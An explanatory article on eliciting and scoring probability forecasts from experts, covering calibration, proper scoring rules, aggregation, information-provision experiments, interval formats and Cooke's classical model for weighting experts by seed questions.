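# Getting calibrated probability forecasts from experts, with and without giving them information first

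## Calibration, scoring and informational treatments

A probability forecast is someone's estimate, from 0 to 100%, of how likely an event is. Governments, companies and research institutes ask experts for these forecasts when there is no long record of similar events from which to calculate frequencies. Examples include the failure of a new kind of reactor, the arrival of artificial intelligence (AI) that matches people at most work, and the harm such AI might do. Researchers call this expert elicitation. The elicitation format is the form in which they ask for the forecast, which can be a percentage, one-in-X odds, a range or a date.

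An expert's probability forecast can change with the elicitation format and with what the expert has just read. Anyone relying on such forecasts therefore needs to judge whether a set of them is good and measure how information changed them. Meteorologists, who can check their forecasts daily, developed much of the theory of judging forecasts. The methods for measuring the effect of information draw heavily on the work of economists who run survey experiments.

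### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, describe checking this against past forecasts: events given a probability of about 80% should have happened about 80% of the time. A reliability diagram, the usual way to show this, plots observed frequency against stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie close to the diagonal.

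In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950) made an early check of calibration on 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast chance was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, since rain was more common when the forecast chance was higher, but the highest forecasts were far too high.

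Checks like this need a lot of forecasts. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% ten times will see six or fewer of the events happen about 12% of the time by luck alone, so six out of ten doesn't establish overconfidence. The result can also depend on how the forecasts are grouped. For one set of rain forecasts at Niamey in Niger, Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different reliability diagrams from 9, 10 and 11 groups. Their algorithm chooses the groups itself, assuming that events given a higher probability happen at least as often as those given a lower one.

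Calibration alone is also fairly easy to achieve. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is calibrated but doesn't help a farmer choose a day to cut hay. This forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. (This is unrelated to "resolving" a question, which means settling it under its written resolution criteria.) Accuracy, meaning how close the probabilities came to what happened, depends on both calibration and resolution.

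### Scoring rules

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. The forecaster who said 80% for ten events, six of which happened, has six errors of 0.2 and four of 0.8, so the score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. Saying 60% each time would have scored (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. The difference, 0.04, is the squared calibration error, (0.8 − 0.6)².

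The 0.24 that remains has nothing to do with calibration. It reflects the difficulty of the questions for someone who cannot tell one event from another. As *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out, following work by Murphy in 1973, the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty is the score a person would get by stating the overall frequency every time. Calibration error and resolution both require grouping the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its observed frequency. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. The four examples below forecast the same ten events, so uncertainty is 0.24 in each.

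| Forecasts for ten events, six of which happen | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four happen), 40% for five (two happen) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 60% for the six that happen, 40% for the four that do not | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The bottom row has by far the worst calibration but the best score. This forecaster separates the events perfectly but gives probabilities much too close to 50%. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, identifies the problem by splitting the score into three different penalties: one for forecasts that vary more or less than the outcomes, one for imperfect correlation with the outcomes, and one for an average forecast that differs from the average outcome. In the bottom row the correlation is perfect,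 so that penalty is zero. The average forecast is 52% and the events happened 60% of the time, which gives a penalty of 0.006. The remaining 0.154 is the penalty for forecasts that vary too little.

Brier worked through a real example of resolution with ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On the 0-to-1 scale used here, the forecasts scored about 0.10, whereas forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21. Brier's original formula gives twice these figures because it adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.

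He designed the score to solve a problem of incentives. Weather forecasters who knew how their office would mark them could gain by "playing the system", that is, by announcing something other than what they believed. A proper scoring rule removes the temptation: under such a rule forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Someone who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of

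p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and only the last term depends on the report, so the best choice is q = p. Plain absolute error fails this test. A person who believes 60% expects an absolute error of 0.48 from an honest report and only 0.40 from claiming certainty, so the rule pays people to exaggerate.

The proof assumes that respondents understand which answers pay best. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023), a survey of methods in economics, describes an experiment by Danz and colleagues in which people reported their beliefs more truthfully when they received no details of the scoring formula than when they received full details. The survey recommends telling respondents that honest answers serve them best and explaining the mathematics only to those who ask.

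The logarithmic score, another proper score that recurs in the study of expert forecasts, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty grows without limit as that probability nears zero, which matters for small risks. If an event happens after one forecaster said 1% and another said 0.1%, their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log penalties are 4.6 and 6.9 (using natural logarithms).

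The quantile score, or pinball score, applies when the forecaster names a value instead of a probability. A 90% quantile forecast is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of falling below. The penalty is 0.9 times the distance between the forecast and the outcome if the outcome is higher, and 0.1 times the distance if it is lower. With a forecast of 50, an outcome of 60 gives a penalty of 9 and an outcome of 40 gives a penalty of 1. The expected penalty is lowest when the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding the forecast.

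Ranges also show that equally well-calibrated forecasts can differ in quality. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated 100,000 outcomes and compared three methods of drawing 95% intervals around them. Each method covered the outcome in 95% of cases, to within a tenth of a percentage point, but the average widths were 3.79, 4.00 and 5.45. Under a proper score that penalizes width and adds a further penalty for every miss, the totals were 10.64, 9.55 and 16.09, so the method with the middle width did best. The narrowest method kept its average width down by shrinking its intervals to a point when the outcome was hardest to predict.

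Gneiting and Raftery also warn that forecasters' scores, in any ranking, are directly comparable only if the forecasters answered the same questions. Someone who answers only near-certain questions will have an excellent Brier score but may have no skill.

### Combining several experts

When experts on a panel disagree, the published figure depends on how the researchers combine their answers. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) opens with an example in which three models put the chance of a hurricane at 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35% and the median is 25%. A third common rule, the logarithmic pool, gives 31%. It converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts the result back into a probability.

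The gap becomes very large for small risks. With one expert at 0.1% and another at 50%, the mean is 25%, while the logarithmic pool is about 3%, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calculates. With nine experts at 0.1% and one at 50%, the mean is 5.1%, the logarithmic pool is 0.2% and the median is 0.1%. A newspaper could report any of these three figures as what experts think, and the largest is about fifty times the smallest.

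Which rule to prefer depends on why the experts disagree. If the expert who said 0.1% has evidence that nearly rules the event out, the combined probability should fall a lot, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this sensitivity to low probabilities as an advantage of the logarithmic pool. But some people type 0.1% just to mean "very small". The logarithmic pool gives that careless answer the same weight, and a single answer of zero makes the combined probability zero. The mean has the opposite weakness, since a few high answers determine it when events are rare. The median resists extremes in both directions, but it ignores how far they are from the middle, even when the outliers are the people who know most. These comparisons assume equal weights. Some methods instead weight experts by their answers to test questions, including the classical model, which has its own performance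 score.

When experts give whole distributions, whoever combines them must also choose between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles. Suppose one expert expects a technology around 2035 and another around 2065, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of five years. Averaging the probabilities they give to each year, known as the linear pool, produces two humps and a standard deviation of about sixteen years. Averaging their quantiles (the two 10% dates, the two 50% dates and so on) produces one hump with the same mean, 2050, but a standard deviation of five years. *Forecast combinations*, a review from 2022, states the general rule that the quantile average is sharper, because the linear pool keeps the disagreement between the experts as extra spread.

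In this example the sharpness looks spurious, because the quantile average puts 68% on the years 2045 to 2055, to which each expert gave about 2%. But in a study by Busetti, reported in the same review, averaging quantiles beat both the linear and the logarithmic pool when the forecasts had large biases. If one expert's forecast is too early and the other's too late, the truth may well lie between them.

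### Informational treatments

An informational treatment is a fact, argument or result that researchers give respondents to measure its effect on their estimates. A respondent's estimate before the treatment is the prior, and the estimate after it is the posterior.

The simplest design is to ask the same people for forecasts before and after giving them the information. Each respondent serves as their own comparison, which helps when the panel is small. The alternative is to assign people at random to groups, or arms. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) distinguishes passive designs, in which the control group receives no information, from active designs, in which the two groups receive different information. With random assignment, news, fatigue and second thoughts affect both arms alike, so a difference between them beyond chance is the effect of the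 treatment. An active design also helps isolate the effect of a message's content, because everyone reads a text on the subject and only the content differs.

Researchers can also collect priors inside a randomised study, which lets them detect individual changes that cancel out in the group average. Suppose that half of a treated group starts at 18% and half at 2%, and all of them read that the best available estimate is 10%. If everyone moves halfway to that estimate, they end at 14% and 6%. The group average stays at 10% although every person changed by four percentage points, so without the priors the researchers would conclude that the information had no effect.

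Haaland and colleagues recommend at least 700 respondents per arm, which gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 15% of a standard deviation. A specialised field may not contain 700 experts, and small expert studies can detect only much larger effects.

The standard measure of movement is the update weight, w, which economists often call the learning rate:

posterior = (1 − w) × prior + w × signal

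The signal is the figure that the respondent is given. A respondent who forecasts 30, reads a figure of 10 and then forecasts 20 has moved halfway to the signal, so w is 0.5. It would be 0 if the respondent had ignored the signal and 1 if they had adopted it.

*Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (2023) shows that, if the prior and the signal both have bell-shaped uncertainty, the sensible weight depends on how certain each person is of their prior and how precise they think the signal is. If both have a standard deviation of 10 points, w is 0.5 and the respondent in the example should end at 20. Someone who also starts at 30 but whose prior has a standard deviation of 5 should use a weight of 0.2 and end at 26. An expert who barely moves may be stubborn, or may have known a lot beforehand.

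To estimate the average weight people put on a signal, researchers compare each person's change with the gap between the signal and that person's prior, then subtract the same relation in the control group. They do this because people who receive no information also tend to drift towards the true figure when they answer a second time, some because they have thought harder and others because they mistyped their first answer. Haaland and colleagues cite estimated weights of 0.39 for a professional inflation forecast, from Armantier and colleagues, and 0.32 for a professional recession forecast, from Roth and Wohlfart. If specialists hold their priors more firmly than the general public does, their weights should be smaller.

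The formula needs a signal in the same units as the estimate. Much of what researchers show to experts on AI has no such figure: an argument about risk, say, or the outcome of a trial. For these cases the benchmark is Bayes' theorem in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability, or odds of 0.43, to the claim that a training programme works, and a trial then finds no effect. If the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of finding no effect is 20% if the programme works and 95% if it does not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.21, and multiplying the odds by it gives 0.09, which is a posterior probability of 8%. If a smaller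 trial had only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect and the same false alarm rate, the ratio would be 0.74 and the posterior 24%. A forecaster who went from 30% to 20% would have reacted too little to the larger trial and slightly too much to the smaller one.

Using odds also avoids the false impression that equal changes in percentage points reflect equally strong evidence. A fall from 30% to 20% implies evidence about 1.7 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A fall from 11% to 1% is also ten points, but it implies evidence about twelve times as likely if the claim is false.

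### Other reasons why an estimate shifts

A respondent's posterior can differ from their prior for reasons other than learning, such as anchoring, in which a number or example seen earlier influences a later estimate, whether or not it is relevant. A person who has just read "10%" may answer lower just because the figure is still in mind. Haaland and colleagues suggest showing some respondents an irrelevant number to measure how much it shifts their answers, and asking for at least some of the posteriors on a different scale from the one used in the information.

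Respondents may also want to please the researcher, which can make a before-and-after design overstate the effect of information. An expert who answers a question, reads a paragraph and then answers the same question again can guess what the paragraph was for. Neutral wording, anonymity and a follow-up survey that appears to come from an unrelated study all help. Researchers can also tell some respondents what they expect of them and measure how much the answers change. In the experiments that Haaland and colleagues review, the answers changed only moderately. But repeating the question can make the design understate the effect, because people like to look consistent and may stick to their first number.

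When weeks separate the two answers, the passage of time is a third possible explanation. In AI, a new model release or a widely reported accident could easily occur between survey rounds. A control group that answers on the same two dates accounts for such events, but it does much less to account for anchoring and the wish to please, since only the treated group has seen the number and the paragraph around it. An active control doesn't remove anchoring either, because each group can anchor on the figure it was shown.

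Follow-up surveys help somewhat to distinguish learning from anchoring, since anchoring fades quickly. Roth and Wohlfart's weight of 0.32 had dropped to 0.13 after two weeks, according to Haaland and colleagues. For house price expectations, Armona and colleagues found a weight of 0.18 at first and 0.13 two months later. The part of an effect that lasts for weeks is hard to attribute to anchoring, but the part that fades may have been either anchoring or learning that people later forgot.

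Even if a study rules all of this out and shows that the information moved an expert from 30% to 20%, the new estimate may not be better. The change raises the Brier penalty from 0.49 to 0.64 if the event happens and lowers it from 0.09 to 0.04 if it doesn't. Over many such questions, 20% gives a lower average penalty than 30% only if the events happen less than a quarter of the time. The update weight doesn't measure that frequency, and a large weight on a misleading signal makes forecasts worse. Updating in line with Bayes' theorem doesn't guarantee improvement either, because the prior or the likelihood ratio may be wrong. Convergence within a panel doesn't show improvement, since the members may all have read the same poor summary.

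To show that information improves forecasts, researchers have to score forecasts made with and without it against what happened. They can do that within months for questions with early answers. For a question about 2050, they can report now how much the information changed the forecasts, but any claim that it improved them has to assume that what helps with short-range questions also helps with long-range ones.

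## Asking experts for a range: interval formats compared

When experts forecast a quantity, such as next year's number of measles cases, researchers often ask them for a range. An 80% interval is a range that the expert thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true value. The hit rate is the share of an expert's intervals that contain the true value, so it should be about 80% for a calibrated expert's 80% intervals.

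Most people's hit rates are far lower than their stated confidence. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), report that 90% intervals contain the correct answer less than half the time on questions such as the length of the Nile. They call this form of overconfidence "overprecision". Haran, Moore and Morewedge, in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010), cite studies that found it in experts as well as novices. Knowing more doesn't necessarily help, because a specialist may centre the range closer to the truth but also make it narrower, which can cancel the benefit.

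How well calibrated people's ranges are depends on the confidence level requested. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) summarises work by Budescu and Du (2007) in which people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right and their 50% intervals were too wide. We would expect this pattern if people barely adjusted the width of a range to the confidence level. If so, good calibration at 70% is weak evidence that they understand their own uncertainty.

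### Producing a range and judging one

Researchers can ask an economist for a range that has a 90% chance of containing next year's inflation rate, or show the economist the range 2% to 4% and ask how likely it is to contain the rate. Both questions concern the same belief, so a consistent person's answers would agree. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) studied how the question format affects the answers, under the name "format dependence". Haran and colleagues recount that this study and related experiments found less overconfidence when people judged a fixed range than when they produced one.

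In two experiments reported in *Subjective probability intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability that the ranges contained the true value. People may even doubt the ranges they gave themselves. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked people for 90% intervals for quantities such as the population of Spain. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, the same people later gave their ranges a much lower chance of being right, such as 50%.

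Winman and colleagues built an elicitation method on this difference. A computer shows a range around some starting value, and the respondent says how likely it is to contain the truth. The computer then narrows the range if the answer is above a target, such as 90%, or widens it if the answer is below, until the answer matches the target. The final ranges were less overprecise than those people produced directly. But when the same people went back to producing their own ranges, they made them as narrow as before, so the method had not taught them to produce better ones.

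### Separate questions for the low and high ends

Respondents who produce their own range can give it in one answer or two. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared a direct request for an 80% interval with a pair of questions. The first question asked for a number that the true answer had a 90% chance of being above, and the second asked for a number that it had a 90% chance of being below. These two numbers enclose 80% of the probability, so the two methods should give the same result.

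In the essay *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author give hit rates of 39% for the direct question and 57% for the pair of questions. If people's errors follow a bell curve, a range with a hit rate of 39% is about 40% as wide as an 80% interval should be, and one with a hit rate of 57% is about 62% as wide. By this measure, splitting the question had the same effect as making the ranges about one and a half times as wide. That is a large gain from a change of wording, but it closes less than half of the gap between 39% and 80%.

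Teigen and Jørgensen asked one group only for the low end of the range and another only for the high end. The ranges formed from the two groups' answers were wider than those from people who gave both ends themselves.

### The four-step question

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, let the experts choose their own confidence level. Their four-step question asks for:

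1. the lowest realistic value
2. the highest realistic value
3. a best guess
4. the chance that the true value lies between the first two answers.

The older three-point question stops after the best guess, and researchers fix the confidence level in advance. The fourth step turns part of the task into judging a range, which people do better than producing one.

Different experts choose different confidence levels, so researchers convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. The usual conversion is a linear stretch. Suppose an expert's best guess is 100 and the range is 80 to 130, with 60% confidence. To get an 80% interval, the researcher multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60:

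lower end = 100 − (100 − 80) × 80/60 ≈ 73

upper end = 100 + (130 − 100) × 80/60 = 140

The linear stretch assumes that each extra percentage point of confidence requires the same extra width. That would be right if the expert thought all values from about 67 to 150 were equally likely and anything outside that range was impossible. Most people think values are less likely the further they are from their best guess, so each extra point should require more width than the last. If the expert's beliefs were bell-shaped, the multiplier would be 1.52 instead of 1.33, and the range would be 70 to 146. If that expert's 60% intervals were perfectly calibrated, stretching them linearly to 80% would give a hit rate of only 74%.

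The formula also assumes that the expert's stated confidence is accurate. If ranges given with 60% confidence contain the truth only 45% of the time, the stretched ranges will also be too narrow. The formula can also produce impossible values. For example, if an expert's best guess is that 90% of patients will survive, with an upper end of 98% and 50% confidence in the range, the upper end stretches to 103%. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), says the research he knows suggests that no mathematical fix for narrow ranges will work consistently, though some psychological fixes might help a lot. He adds that he doesn't know this literature very well.

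Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies, two with epidemiologists and public health experts (21 and 24 people) and one with 34 ecologists and biologists. The experts predicted rates of infectious disease or the populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, their 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). The researchers describe this as a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but those studies had different participants and questions.

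Better evidence comes from the second and third studies, which compared the four-step and three-point questions directly in a total of 58 experts. The four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be almost nothing or very large.

Mandel and colleagues later used a slightly modified four-step question with 550 members of online panels in Canada and the United States, who estimated percentages such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. The hit rates for 80% intervals in the three experiments were 65%, 67% and 62%, not much below the experts' 68%. The linear stretch can't explain much of the shortfall from 80%, because the participants' average confidence was about 74%, so most ranges needed little stretching. For a calibrated person with that confidence and bell-shaped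 beliefs, the formula would reduce the hit rate only from 80% to about 78%.

### The IDEA protocol

The four-step question is also part of the IDEA protocol, a procedure for whole panels that Hanea and colleagues described in 2017 and Hemming and colleagues in 2018. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Each expert first studies the question and answers it privately. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss why they differ. After that, each gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically, sometimes with weights based on test questions, so the panel doesn't have to reach a consensus.

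Combining ranges can improve calibration even if nobody learns anything. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed two earlier datasets, one of them Soll and Klayman's, and found that several simple rules for combining ranges reduced the overconfidence of individuals. One rule is to average the low ends and the high ends separately. This leaves the typical width unchanged but moves the centre closer to the truth, because individual errors partly cancel.

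Suppose five people give 80% intervals that each have a hit rate of 39%. If their errors are bell-shaped, independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the average of their ranges would have a hit rate of about 75%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they had read the same reports, the hit rate would be only 49%.

The private first estimate matters because it records what each expert thought before hearing from the others, including views that a confident colleague might have discouraged. Discussion can then improve individual estimates by adding facts that only one member knew, or by showing that two members had read the question differently, one counting confirmed cases and the other all infections. But it can also make the experts' errors more alike, so that averaging cancels fewer of them. If the panel's ranges agree closely after discussion, the experts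 may be better informed, or their estimates may only have become less independent.

The protocol collects estimates before and after discussion, so organisers can score both rounds once they know the true values. Experts' estimates might change just because they think again, so to isolate the effect of discussion, organisers would also need a second group whose members reconsider their estimates alone.

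### Spreading probability over bins

Haran and colleagues calculate a range from respondents' probabilities instead of asking respondents for the range directly. In their method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), respondents see the full range of possible values divided into bins and give each bin a probability, with the total fixed at 100%. Suppose someone forecasting a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit gives 5% to the 40s, 25% to the 50s, 45% to the 60s, 20% to the 70s and 5% to the 80s. To calculate a 90% interval, the researchers start with the most likely bin, the 60s, and add neighbouring bins until the total reaches 90%, which gives a range from 50 to 79. If a whole bin would take the total above 90%, they include only part of it.

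Three experiments tested the method. In the first, 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead. In the second, 116 people recruited online did the same for Washington, DC. In the third, 334 people in Pittsburgh estimated the years in which twentieth-century US presidents first won election.

| Experiment | Hit rate of direct 90% intervals | Hit rate of 90% intervals from bins |
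|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh temperature | 74% | 88% |
| Washington temperature | 29% | 74% |
| Presidents' election years | 54% | 77% |

The bins gave higher hit rates each time, but the rates came close to 90% only in the first experiment. The improvement came from wider ranges, since the midpoints were no closer to the truth. For the election years, the average width doubled from 18 years to 36. The direct intervals for Washington came from only 24 people, so the 29% is very uncertain.

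The Pittsburgh experiment also tested separate questions for the low and high ends, which had the same 74% hit rate as the direct question. Ranges from the separate questions averaged 33°F wide, compared with 24°F from the direct question and 32°F from bins. A few participants gave extremely wide answers, which raised the average width without raising the hit rate much. The equal hit rates seem to contradict Soll and Klayman's result, but every participant answered in all three formats, in a random order that the researchers did not record, so practice with one format could have affected answers in the next.

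Haran and colleagues concluded that practice with the bins was useful because it taught people to consider more possibilities. In the election experiment, people who used the bins first and then gave ordinary 90% intervals made them 21 years wide on average, compared with 16 years for those who started with ordinary intervals.

Hu and Simmons dispute this. They suspect that people who see a row of bins feel they should put something in most of them, including those they consider impossible. This would widen the calculated range even though they were no less sure. To test this, Hu and Simmons (*Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, 2023) asked people for a best guess and measured their confidence in it the same way whether or not they had filled in bins. Their ten experiments had 11,157 participants, according to their conference poster, *Does Providing a Belief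 Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2021).

In one experiment, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their predictions were within five points of the result 38% of the time, but the fans on average put the chance of this at about 60%. Fans who had filled in bins put it about four percentage points higher than fans who had given only a prediction. In another experiment, 1,816 people guessed what share of survey respondents preferred one thing to another, for example Christmas to Thanksgiving. Filling in bins again raised confidence by four to five percentage points, whether people did it before or after guessing, and did not make the guesses more accurate. A third experiment found no effect. Across all ten experiments, the bins usually raised confidence, apparently because filling them in strengthened what people already believed.

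Hu and Simmons replicated the wider ranges in most of the experiments where they checked, but they could not replicate the lasting effect on later intervals. So the bins seem to produce wider ranges, but the claim that they make people less overconfident looks wrong. A researcher who only needs a range that contains the truth more often may still prefer the bins. But if the extra width comes from people's reaction to the page, nothing ensures that it is the right amount.

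Haran and colleagues' own second experiment supports this worry. Participants who saw ten main bins gave a positive probability to about four of them on average, while those who saw twenty did so for about six. The second group would have needed about eight bins to cover the same span, so the finer division produced narrower ranges.

*Elicitations of Confidence* (Campbell, 2024) raises a similar problem with the alternative to bins. In seven studies, people who spread probability over all the possible answers gave their favourite answer a higher probability, on average, than people who chose an answer and then rated their confidence in it. In three of the four preregistered studies, the difference came from people in the second group who gave their chosen answer less than 50%, which makes no sense with two options because the other answer must then be more likely. When Campbell removed these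 responses, the difference disappeared. A gap between two formats can therefore come from confused answers to one of them, so the gap alone doesn't show which format captures what people believe.

### Why the ranges are too narrow

Winman and colleagues tentatively suggest one explanation, a naive sampling model, in which people recall a few similar cases and treat them as if they showed the full spread of possibilities. Suppose someone estimating a city's population recalls four comparable cities and gives the smallest and largest populations as the range. If all five cities are random draws from the same group, the city being estimated has a one in five chance of being the smallest and the same chance of being the largest, so the range will contain its population only 60% of the time. But if a researcher supplies the range, the person can use the share of the four remembered cities that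 fall inside it as the probability, and that share is correct on average.

The model explains why judging a range is easier than producing one. It also fits the finding that asking for the low and high ends separately helps, if people search their memory again for the second. It could also explain why experts remain so overconfident with the four-step question. An expert who judges a range made from four remembered cases learns nothing by consulting the same four cases again. However, Teigen and Jørgensen's participants lowered their confidence when they judged their own ranges, so people must sometimes use more information than the cases that produced the range.

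Another possibility is that people deliberately give up accuracy to be informative. "Between 1800 and 2000" is a safe answer to many questions about dates, but it isn't much use. People who give a narrow "90%" range and then say it has a 50% chance of being right may have understood their uncertainty and ignored the instruction. The discussion that follows *The case for overconfidence is overstated* includes the related objection that most of these studies don't reward people for honest ranges. Researchers could do so with the quantile score, under which the honest answer to each of Soll and Klayman's two questions is the best one.

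The wish to be informative can't fully explain this overconfidence, though. The four-step question lets an expert give a usefully narrow range and then report low confidence in it, yet both experts and members of the public still reported too much confidence.

Anchoring on the best guess has the least support. If people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it, those who state it first should give narrower ranges. This is one reason the four-step question asks for the low and high ends first. Mandel and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning people to give their best guess either before or after the range. The average widths in the three experiments were 42, 44 and 39 percentage points when the best guess came first, and 43, 41 and 42 when it came last. None of the differences in width or hit rate was statistically significant. Soll and Klayman also found that the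 position of the middle value made no difference to hit rates, but Block and Harper (1991) found better calibration when people wrote down a best guess first.

Asking for the best guess last may make it slightly more accurate. Best guesses were off by about 20 percentage points on average in that order and about 22 in the other. Mandel and colleagues' combined estimate of the effect is 0.29 standard deviations, but only one of nine separate tests was significant. They don't think the gain justifies asking three extra questions solely to improve the best guess. A researcher who needs a range anyway loses nothing by asking for it first.

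### From quiz questions to experts' forecasts

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question on specialists answering questions in their own fields, but had only 79 participants in all. The experiments on bins and question order mostly used members of the public, and many questions had answers on a fixed scale, such as a percentage or a year between 1900 and 1999. The Pittsburgh temperature forecasts were unusually easy in one respect, because city residents usually have a good idea of the normal temperature range there.

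Experts forecasting something unprecedented have no such record to draw on. If overprecision comes from recalling too few similar cases, it could well be worse for these forecasts, but none of these experiments tested that. Asking separately for low and high values is easy to adapt to them, since the researcher doesn't need a prior view about which answers are possible. Bins are harder to adapt because they require one. To ask when a new technology will arrive, the researcher has to decide where the last bin ends, how finely to divide the years before it and whether to include a bin for "never". The experts may take this layout as a hint about which dates are reasonable. The researcher could measure how much the layout affects the final range by showing different layouts to randomly chosen members of the panel.

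## Weighting experts by test questions: the classical model

Besides changing the question, analysts can deal with overconfident experts by testing them and relying mainly on those who do well. In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a method for this that became known as the classical model. Analysts have since used it to study volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets, air traffic control errors and foodborne diseases.

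### From answers to weights

Each expert answers two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the client cares about, which no one can answer from existing data. The seed questions come from the same field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016, and the answer was 200.

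For each question, the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the two middle bands and 5% in the highest. With 20 seed questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit these expected ones. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, starts from the relative information between the observed shares s and the expected shares p, added up over the four bands:

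I = Σ s × ln(s / p)

This measure is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. The analyst multiplies it by 2N, where N is the number of seeds. If the expert's quantiles are right and the seeds are independent, the result approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value under this distribution, the probability that a calibrated expert would fit at least this badly by luck.

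Suppose expert A's 20 true values fall 1, 9, 9 and 1. The relative information is zero and the score is 1. Expert B's fall 4, 6, 6 and 4, so

I = 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.45) ≈ 0.31

Multiplying by 40 gives about 12.4, and the score is about 0.006. The score falls very quickly as the ranges miss more often:

| True values in the four bands | Hit rate of the 90% ranges | Calibration score |
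|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 60% | 0.006 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 50% | 0.0001 |

B is no worse than most people in the quiz studies that Moore and Healy describe.

The score also penalises bias. An expert whose counts are 1, 3, 15 and 1 has a perfect 90% hit rate but guesses too low on 16 of the 20 questions, and scores about 0.03.

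The scores of perfectly calibrated experts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a gap between 0.3 and 0.9 can easily be luck. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the expert is calibrated. The score also depends on the number of seeds. An expert with B's proportions on only ten seeds (2, 3, 3 and 2) would score 0.10 instead of 0.006, and many studies have had about ten.

Cooke adds an information score to penalise vague answers. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains all the experts' quantiles and the true value, if known, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than a uniform distribution over this interval. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, the distribution is uniform on a logarithmic scale. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70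 score 0.55, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.15.

The analyst averages the information score over the seeds and calculates each expert's weight:

weight = calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off

Suppose A gives wide ranges and has an average information score of 0.55, while B gives narrow ones and averages 1.15. Multiplying each expert's calibration score by their information score gives 0.55 for A and 0.007 for B, so A gets about 99% of the weight and B about 1%. Cooke intended calibration to dominate the weights like this. Calibration scores on a panel often differ by factors of thousands and information scores only by small factors, so information scores mostly matter for the relative weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

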